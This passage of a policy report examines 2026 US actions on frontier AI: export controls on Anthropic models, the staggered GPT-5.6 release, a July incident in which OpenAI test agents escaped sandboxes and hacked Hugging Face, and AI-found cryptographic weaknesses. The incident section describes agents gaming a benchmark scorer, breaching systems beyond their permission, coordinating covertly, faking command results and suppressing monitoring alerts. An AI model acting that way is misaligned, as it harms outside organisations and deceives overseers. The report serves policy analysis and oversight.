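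One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, which is hard to reconcile with a ban that applied to Canadians. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology. Four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had first gone through the interagency and public notice process that they said the law requires. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, lists all their questions. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that this kind of letter didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026).

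The controls may also be open to a constitutional objection. EFF, a digital rights group, compares them with the controls on encryption software in the 1990s, when courts recognized code as a form of speech. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, arguing in part that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials". Because Commerce lifted the controls a week later, a court may never decide whether they were legal.

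The export-control letter had an odd gap for a security measure, because it did not stop an American criminal from using Fable 5. It ended public access only because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, and a company that verified passports could have kept serving Americans. Transformer argues that officials knew Anthropic would have to shut down the model and used export law to block it for everyone.

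### Other laws the government could have used

Commerce could have added the models to its public list of controlled items. The Biden administration had created a category for model weights, but Trump's BIS rescinded that rule in May 2025. A new listing would have been fairer because it would have applied to every company with a comparable model, but it would have taken longer. A rule about weights also wouldn't clearly cover people who only use a model over the internet.

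Sanctions law reaches further than export controls in some ways. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the President can restrict many kinds of dealings with foreigners, and Treasury already bars some cloud services to Russia. But the act exempts informational materials, which may include a model's answers. Treasury also has no direct equivalent of a private letter that imposes a license requirement overnight.

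The Harvard essay considers a third option, a 2019 executive order on information technology, and finds it even weaker. The order was designed for imports from foreign adversaries, such as telecommunications equipment, not for exports to the whole world. None of these laws gives officials clear power to stop Americans from using an American model.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, Cairncross's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its release. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the administration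 would approve customers case by case. Officials reportedly thought a staggered release would help intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals or hostile governments got the model.

OpenAI started the preview the next day with about 20 organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The company had planned to release the model to everyone. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and said this kind of process should not become the default, because it keeps the best tools from users and defenders.

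OpenAI's tests suggest why officials were interested. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the series, did about as well as Claude Mythos Preview on the browser-exploit benchmark ExploitBench, with roughly a third of the output tokens. It also found bugs and building blocks for exploits in Chromium and Firefox. But it didn't produce a complete working exploit by itself, and OpenAI rated it below the company's "Critical" level for hacking.

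CAISI then did more testing, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed the "green light" description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

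OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). In their August letter, five Democratic senators asked what legal authority officials rely on when they request changes to a model, particularly if they raise the possibility of export controls.

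### The part that testing played

Testing was involved at every stage, but the public can't see how much it affected most of the decisions.

| Decision | Known testing | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Release of Fable 5, June 9 | The government, AISI and others tested the safeguards | What the government's testers found |
| Export controls, June 12 | Amazon's report; Commerce says it made its own assessment | Whether CAISI tried the bypass first |
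| Mythos 5 for named partners, June 26 | Commerce assessed the risk of diversion to the wrong users | How it assessed that risk |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June 26 | OpenAI's tests; officials saw the model's capabilities in advance | Whether a test result prompted the request |
| End of the controls, June 30 | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards | What standard they had to meet |
| Public release of GPT-5.6, July 9 | CAISI did additional tests | The results and the standard |

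The June 12 decision is the hardest to assess. Kessler told the House hearing that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. About a day passed between Jassy's warning and Lutnick's letter, which is long enough to reproduce a jailbreak and try a few other models, but probably too short to learn how many kinds of attack the jailbreak allows. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

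Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong." If that is accurate, their judgment supports Anthropic's decision to release Fable 5 more than the government's decision to restrict it. But strong safeguards can still have a narrow weakness, and CAISI hasn't published its results. Officials had reportedly told it to pause public reports just before the letter went out.

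Officials didn't base any of the decisions on a published threshold, and the NSA's classified benchmark wasn't due until August 1. In June, an official told Axios that other models on the market didn't exceed the level Mythos had reached. That is a rough standard at best, because officials could have judged GPT-5.6 Sol to have reached that level or not, depending on the test. It matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench but could not build a complete browser exploit on its own, which Anthropic said Mythos Preview had done.

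### Whether this was licensing

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it can sell a product and faces a penalty for selling without it. Anthropic was subject to a license requirement for 18 days, but it applied only to foreign users and began after the models were already on sale. OpenAI was under no such requirement, so whether the government had created licensing in practice depends mainly on why OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6.

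Critics think OpenAI agreed because of an implied threat. In mid-June, the same official told Axios that any future model past the Mythos level would need to go through the government before release. Less than two weeks later, officials made their request to OpenAI, whose main competitor had just lost its newest products within hours. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the program is voluntary "in name only". OpenAI's explanation fits this view reasonably well. It called the preview the "strongest path to broader availability", which suggests it expected a refusal to cause longer delays.

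The clearest evidence came at the July hearing, after GPT-5.6 was public. A congressman asked Kessler, the official who runs export controls, how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers who departed from the process in the June order were now aware of this. His answer came too late to influence OpenAI's decision, but he was describing export controls as a possible consequence of declining a voluntary program.

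The administration points to the June order, which disclaims any mandatory licensing. The disclaimer applies to only one section of the order, so Commerce did not violate it by using export law. The government also had a reasonable need to act before its voluntary framework was ready, because hostile governments could have used a dangerous model long before August. A Commerce spokesman stressed that the department had worked quickly to resolve its concerns. OpenAI had also reportedly supported the order and may have seen some value in official testing. No public evidence shows that anyone explicitly threatened the company.

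On balance, the critics are right about the largest developers. Whatever the order promises, a company that sells a hosted model at the Mythos level now has good reason to expect trouble if it ignores a government request. The critics' argument is weaker for companies with less capable models, which officials said they weren't trying to restrict. It would also be weaker if a developer released a Mythos-level model over officials' objections and Commerce did nothing.

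Many of the critics do not object to licensing itself. On June 10, two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protections against favoritism. The export controls had no published criteria, deadlines or appeal process. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that even the administration didn't seem to know what would satisfy it.

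The lack of criteria also makes it hard to rule out retaliation. The Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court over its supply-chain label, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Sacks denied that the dispute and the controls were connected. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about powerful models generally, not only about Anthropic, but OpenAI got a request before its launch while Anthropic got an order afterward. Either Anthropic's alleged refusal to cooperate or hostility toward the company could explain the difference.

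Foreign customers lost access without a say in the dispute. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said, "It is never a good idea to have one option," according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. A British member of Parliament said hospitals had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that a week earlier, Trump had told agencies to make sure no company could cut off AI systems that American forces depend on. Allies now worried that Washington could cut off systems they depended on. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses, but that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centers or chips to make the administration reconsider.

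## The July 2026 break-in by AI agents under test and the federal guidance that followed

In July 2026, several OpenAI models got out of their test environment while the company was testing how well they could hack. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, and into OpenAI's own research systems. Nobody had told them to attack either company. No federal rule required OpenAI to report the break-in, and the guidance that federal agencies issued in October is voluntary.

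### How a hacking test became an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests how well models build exploits. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Each *agent*, a separate running copy of a model, worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through a shared server that was connected to the internet. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so safety depended heavily on the sandboxes.

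OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to May. On May 12, an agent in training left a note for other agents on the shared server. Two weeks later, an agent used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed this kind of activity in late May, but word of it apparently didn't reach the right people. When heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the server on July 4, the leaders of the response didn't know that agents were using it as a message board. Their staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

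OpenAI let two outside groups study how the agents behaved: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), by one of the investigators, reported that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

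Within hours, the agents found a way to get the answers without doing the tasks. But some had read the paper describing the benchmark and wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and computers that the group could share.

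OpenAI later changed its explanation of the break-in. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and said they had broken in to get the test's answers. In August, it said most of the agents already had an answer and were trying to make it look legitimate. Hiding the answers better might therefore not have prevented the attack. The attack was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer.

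Tasks that may have been impossible contributed to the break-in. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the break-in. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents that drove the attack also used extremely large amounts of computing time. Evaluators allow long attempts so that they don't underestimate a model's abilities, but a stuck agent can spend the extra time looking for a way to cheat.

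### What the agents broke into

On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that people had accidentally left exposed online. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and by July 12 they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents also used accounts on four other online services.

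From July 13 to July 19, agents attacked OpenAI's own network and eventually gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. By then, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its systems and, on July 16, announced it.

Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after someone had notified the FBI. OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the activity. Both accounts can be true if the team discovered it independently, but after the FBI had been notified.

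Some agents recognized that they were going too far. One reasoned that using the leaked credentials was "arguably unauthorized" but stayed focused on the goal. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Training a model to recognize a limit evidently does not ensure that it stops there, particularly when other agents urge it on.

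The break-in also provides a kind of evidence that most hacking tests can't, because Hugging Face was a real company with a security team. The agents got deep into its production systems without inside help, which suggests that high scores on simulated networks carry over to real ones. But the agents had far more computing time than most attackers could afford, and the security team caught them. The break-in is weaker evidence about what a single agent could do against the same company.

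METR's findings are the best public account of why the agents acted as they did, but their scope was narrow. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of the report's opening, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week. METR took no payment, and OpenAI removed little that mattered to the conclusions. Under the agreement, the investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage or the quality of the company's own investigation.

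Agents deliberately produced false command results in more than 7% of the transcripts. The examples investigators found were easy to spot, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Still, investigators of future incidents will have to consider that agents may have altered the evidence.

### An intrusion, an accident and a disobedient model

For Hugging Face, this was in most respects an ordinary intrusion, in which the agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to get into its servers. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, generally requires a person to have knowingly or intentionally gained access without permission. OpenAI says no human directed the agents, so it is unclear whose intent a prosecutor could prove.

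For OpenAI, the break-in was also a failure of containment, more like a laboratory accident than a crime. Federal inspectors visit laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs, but no federal agency is required to inspect the places where companies test AI models.

The models had also acted outside their instructions. AI researchers call this a failure of *alignment*, the effort to make models behave as their developers and users intend. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. A better sandbox would have contained these agents, but the model would still have been inclined to cheat wherever it ran next. Better alignment training might have made the attack less likely, but no developer can yet rely on training alone.

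The government's testing program focused instead on what attackers could do with a model once they had access to it. The main model in the July attack had no planned release, so the government might never have received the early access described in the June order, even if the framework had been ready in time.

### Who responded and what OpenAI had to report

Apart from the FBI's involvement, the early federal response was mostly warnings. Pete Waterman, the director of FedRAMP, said that companies unable to respond to AI threats at machine speed shouldn't sell to the government, according to MeriTalk. CAISI, NSA and CISA later wrote the October guidance, but none of them has general authority to make an AI developer follow it.

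Alex Goryachev wrote on his personal website in August that OpenAI had no federal duty to report an attack by its agents. The closest law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, but CISA was still finalizing the rule that would require covered operators to report major incidents within 72 hours. The act is meant for organizations such as hospitals and pipeline companies and may not cover OpenAI or Hugging Face.

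California, New York and Illinois have laws that require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define in the same way. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that these laws probably didn't cover the break-in. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm such as bodily injury. The fourth requires that the model use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, that it do so outside a test designed to produce that behavior, and that the event show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

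At the time of the analysis, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's August findings about faked records make the deception condition easier to meet. The catastrophe condition is still hard to meet because the agents did limited damage and hurt nobody. Even if the laws applied, OpenAI would have had to provide little more than the date and a short summary.

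State attorneys general looked for other ways to get information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. The word "released" is misleading for the main model, which OpenAI used only internally. The distinction matters for policy because a law that applied only to released models would not have covered that model.

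### The October guidance

CyberScoop's October 16 article on guidance for test environments and NSA's October 20 announcement of guidance on incidents are about the same document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA. Its introduction contains a passage that Johnson quoted in the CyberScoop article, and its title matches the one in NSA's announcement. CAISI wrote NIST's share.

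The document defines a *control incident* as one in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to keep them on task or under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. The July break-in qualifies. An attack does not qualify if a criminal hijacked the agent with hidden instructions or if the operator ordered the attack.

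In its announcement, NSA (2026) defines the term more narrowly, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The difference would have mattered in May, when an agent reached the internet from a closed sandbox. The agent had broken a control, so it probably met the document's definition, but it may not yet have affected anyone outside OpenAI. Companies should follow the document's definition because it lets them act on a warning before someone gets hurt.

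The ten practices are meant to help developers prevent incidents, prepare for them and respond quickly. They fall into five stages, and OpenAI's experience shows why each is there:

| Stage | Practices | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff ready to respond | Agents reached the internet through a shared server |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors | A team saw warning signs in May, but the leaders of the July 5 response didn't know about the message board |
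| Respond | Keep and analyze evidence; shut down the activity | OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19 |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before restarting | OpenAI restarted tests after rebuilding the server, and agents escaped again |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; inform the public | Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI disclosed its part |

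The recovery stage might have made the most difference. If OpenAI had checked in early July whether agents could still reach the internet, it could have kept the tests paused until that access was blocked. The agencies also want senior executives to help decide whether to pause or restart work, after staff have explained the risks.

The agencies advise companies not to rely only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and recommend outside auditors. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that companies depend on AI monitors because there are too many agents, working too fast, for people to supervise. A realistic version of the advice would have software do most of the monitoring, while people test the monitors and investigate serious alarms.

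OpenAI's break-in was the most serious known case, but Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported that models had escaped tests and hacked real organizations or websites that summer. NIST had already held a workshop on AI incidents in May, with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating the agency's general guidelines for responding to cyber incidents as one of the next steps.

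### Pressure from the Senate and California

On October 13, three days before the guidance came out, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the administration. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Rounds, a Republican, chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* names the recipients as Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and chair of the White House's AI task force, and Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser.

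The senators wanted CAISI to lead development of measurable safety and security standards, including standards for test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). They proposed federal test sites at CAISI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories, where evaluators would look for escape attempts as well as hacking ability. Checking for escape attempts would fill a gap, since official tests have mostly measured ability.

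They also wanted universities and more private companies to test models. OpenAI had invited METR to investigate. The company controls which outsiders can use its unreleased models, and nondisclosure agreements limit what they can publish. Adding testers would help only if they could also choose what to examine.

California went further on November 16, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, ignored warning signs and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The suit relies on two laws that were not written for AI: California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers harm to rights that a whole community shares.

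According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two figures may not count the same things, and some incidents may have been trivial, so the court will need to see what OpenAI did not disclose.

Bonta wants court orders to end the alleged practices, repayment of money OpenAI improperly obtained, the surrender of related profits and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of about 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total only about $265,000. Counting each misled customer instead could produce a far larger total. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than the penalties, however the court counts violations.

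OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it would keep working with the attorney general. The escapes at other companies support his claim that the problem is shared, but they don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. A problem that affects the whole industry is also a reason for rules that cover all of it.

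The state's case may depend partly on how predictable the attack was. Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta considers it "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI had called it unprecedented. OpenAI could hardly have predicted that 700 agents would attack Hugging Face. But it had seen agents pass notes and reach the internet weeks earlier, and by then it could have foreseen a more general risk that they would get into someone else's systems.

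### Whether voluntary guidance is enough

The best argument for voluntary guidance is that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. The agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing how companies carry out the ten practices. A regulation that required a particular sandbox design could soon be obsolete, and companies might spend money complying with it that would be better spent on newer defenses. OpenAI's behavior after July 21 also supports the voluntary approach. The company published a detailed report, worked with the security company CrowdStrike, gave METR access to the agents' reasoning and delayed some of its most advanced training.

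But OpenAI did all of this after another company had caught OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face never agreed to bear the risks of the test and had no say in the precautions. IAPS's analysis, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, points out that policymakers and the public depend on voluntary disclosure to learn about the break-in. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked for standards set and enforced by the government and for mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws.

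Mandatory reporting is easier to justify than mandatory technical designs. A duty to report can stay useful as the technology changes, and it takes a company little work compared with rebuilding its test systems. If the law had required a short notice whenever an agent reached the internet without permission, the team that saw this happen in May would have had to tell someone responsible for reporting it, and OpenAI's leaders would probably have known about the problem before they restarted the tests. A reporting requirement would not have made OpenAI's alarms work better in July.

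Such a duty could produce too many reports to be useful. Senators Cantwell and Rounds cited revelations that agents may have caused "tens of thousands" of incidents at OpenAI without its staff noticing. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most events, which companies could combine. For urgent events, they suggest a quick notice followed by a fuller account. An agent's break-in to another organization's systems should clearly count as urgent. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones, according to The Decoder.

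Voluntary reporting also puts candid companies at a disadvantage. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A competitor that published nothing would have given the state less to use against it. Requiring every frontier developer to report, with protection for trade secrets, would reduce the incentive to withhold information.

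## The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and the companies told the US government first, although the June executive order on frontier models didn't require them to. According to several press reports, the NSA had by then asked the companies to pause this kind of research.

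### What public-key cryptography protects

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never shared a secret set up a private connection. Each user has a public key, which anyone can see, and a private key, which nobody else has. A browser and a bank's website use these keys to agree on a temporary secret, then encrypt their traffic with a faster cipher, usually AES. The same mathematics makes digital signatures possible. A phone maker signs a software update with its private key, and the phone checks the signature with the maker's public key.

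The most common public-key systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, for example, but recovering them from the product is extremely slow on an ordinary computer. A large enough quantum computer could reverse the calculations behind both systems. *Post-quantum* algorithms run on ordinary computers but use different mathematics, which experts expect to withstand quantum computers too. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in 2024. Two of them use *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

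Cryptographers believe these problems are hard mainly because experts have tried for years to solve them and failed. AI models can now make many more expert-level attempts in a short time.

### The HAWK result in July

NIST was considering HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, as a further post-quantum standard, and the scheme had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on July 28, 2026, reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

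Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each bit doubles the number of steps an attack needs, so halving the strength cuts an attacker's work by far more than half. An attacker who can try a trillion steps per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to break a scheme with 128 bits of strength, but only seven months to break one with 64 bits.

The model also sped up a known attack on a version of AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The full cipher has ten rounds, so the result doesn't threaten it.

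Outsiders can check the HAWK finding more easily than the AES one. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can run the HAWK code against a weakened version of the scheme and see it recover keys within hours. No one can run the AES attack to completion, and although a computer-checked proof helps, an expert still has to confirm that the theorem describes the attack correctly. Any agency that receives such a finding therefore needs its own cryptographers.

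Green also argued, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, that there could be no better time for AI to get good at finding weaknesses, because the world is already replacing its public-key algorithms. He meant a "public" capability, which designers could use to discard weak schemes early. The weaknesses disclosed in December, however, are in systems already in use, and the details are secret.

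### What the companies disclosed and withheld

In the joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". No patch can fix such a flaw, so users have to switch to other algorithms. The companies said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public.

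They didn't name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They said they were restricting access to the findings and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum standards several years from now. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and to move critical systems sooner. This is some of the best public evidence of how serious the findings are, because a rushed migration is expensive and the companies know the details.

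The weaknesses may still be a long way from a usable attack. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials about faster-than-expected progress. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Coincidental timing caused some of the public confusion. On November 30, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of most of the new standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers found the papers interesting but not a threat to systems in use. The companies say the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to those papers.

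### The official responses

On December 2, three days before the companies' statement, NSA advised owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These systems already faced a January 1 deadline under NSA's rules (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). NSA also told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that many websites use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

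On the same day, NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office issued a calmer joint statement. They said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They noted that President Trump had signed Executive Order 14412 in June to speed up the transition. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the call for faster migration.

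Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery on December 3 and also saw "no immediate threat", according to an article in The Register quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that the center considered the discovery new and valid. The confirmation makes it unlikely that the American warning was a misunderstanding or a publicity exercise. But US officials had briefed the center, and it is unclear whether the center's own experts reproduced the result.

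A weakness that poses "no immediate threat" can still be a reason to "immediately accelerate" migration, because spies can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. NSA says adversaries are already doing this. Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years, an attack becomes practical in ten years, and the hospital needs five years to migrate. Any traffic recorded during those five years will become readable while it is still sensitive. Migrating in one year would reduce the exposure to one year's traffic. Replacing signatures is less urgent, because an attacker can't forge one until the attack works.

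### Whether NSA asked for a pause

The Information first reported that OpenAI had paused some cryptographic work, and The New York Times then reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work at the NSA's request. On December 6, Reuters added Google to the list in a story that Geo News republished as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Reuters cited two unnamed people who said Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei also reported a request to pause but said it was unclear whether every company had complied.

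The outlets may have relied on some of the same people, so the four reports may not be independent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to confirming government involvement on the record. He said on a podcast that who sees what and when was a decision "the government correctly has decided they get to make."

NSA responded on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" and was working with the companies to protect them from foreign spies (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points out that the agency did not say whether it had asked anyone to pause or narrow cryptographic research. Its response is compatible with a request to pause one sensitive line of research while other work continued. On this evidence,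 NSA probably did make such a request. Soghoian goes further and writes that NSA has "shut down" the research, which implies an order that nobody has documented.

Reuters also reported that NSA had shared proposed rules with the companies. People doing sensitive cryptographic work would need government security clearances, commercial users would have less ability to search for weaknesses, and NSA would get a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The companies' new safeguards already partly implement the proposed limit on commercial users.

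The main reason for a pause is intelligence officials' fear that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption. The companies largely oversee their own security. Critics reply that foreign researchers will make the same discoveries anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, a two-month pause gives up about two-thirds of the lead in this field. Requiring clearances would also exclude many foreign experts who work for American companies, and some cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

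The risk of theft is a stronger reason to improve security than to halt the research. The work could continue in a closed facility with the NSA's help, and defenders would still learn which algorithms to replace.

### Why a hacking benchmark would probably have missed this

Hacking tests rarely require new mathematics. A typical cryptography puzzle contains a planted mistake, such as a program that reuses a number it should use only once. Testers can't build a puzzle around a new attack on a sound algorithm, because they don't know of one. If they asked models to break a standard elliptic curve, every model would fail until one succeeded, so the earlier scores wouldn't indicate that a break was near.

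The HAWK attack also cost roughly 600 times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on the British institute's hardest simulated network. Most benchmarks don't allow a researcher to work with the model, as one did on the HAWK attack.

A hacking threshold might have flagged Mythos Preview anyway, since it was excellent at hacking too. But mathematical and hacking ability don't always go together. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on mathematics contests but was far behind on hacking puzzles. Mathematics contests are far easier than research, so V4 Pro may be no good at breaking ciphers, but testers couldn't determine that from its hacking score.

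Evaluators could build a better test from weakened algorithms, with shorter keys or fewer rounds, and measure how far each model gets. They could also use schemes that experts broke after the model's training ended. NSA could ask a model to find attacks that the agency already knows but has never published, a test that probably no one else in the government could run. The public doesn't know whether NSA's classified benchmark covers codebreaking.

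Even a good test score would show only that a model might find weaknesses, not which algorithms are weak. The companies learned which ones were weak by doing the research, so oversight depended on the companies deciding to look for weaknesses and report them.

### Whether to report to NSA or NIST

The companies reportedly disclosed the weaknesses to both NSA and CAISI, which is part of NIST. NSA's cryptographers can check a difficult attack, and the agency may know whether a foreign government already has it. But NSA also breaks codes, so it may have reason to exploit a weakness before others fix it. Soghoian asks whether NSA already knew about these weaknesses, a question nobody without access to classified information can answer. The government weighs secrecy against safety through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which he considers biased.

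NIST sets the standards that civilian agencies and much of industry follow, so it must decide how long RSA and elliptic curves remain acceptable. Soghoian wants NIST, rather than NSA, to speak for the government because many cryptographers distrust NSA. So far, NIST has communicated poorly. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing research that Anthropic had reported, apparently the published lattice papers. It named no vulnerable algorithms, and Soghoian acknowledges that NSA has provided more useful technical information. NIST is also not fully insulated from NSA. In 2014, it withdrew a random-number generator from its recommendations after leaked documents raised suspicions that NSA had weakened it.

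In December, NSA told people to migrate instead of keeping quiet about the weaknesses, which counts somewhat against the worst fear. But private companies also knew of them, so NSA could not have been sure of keeping them secret.

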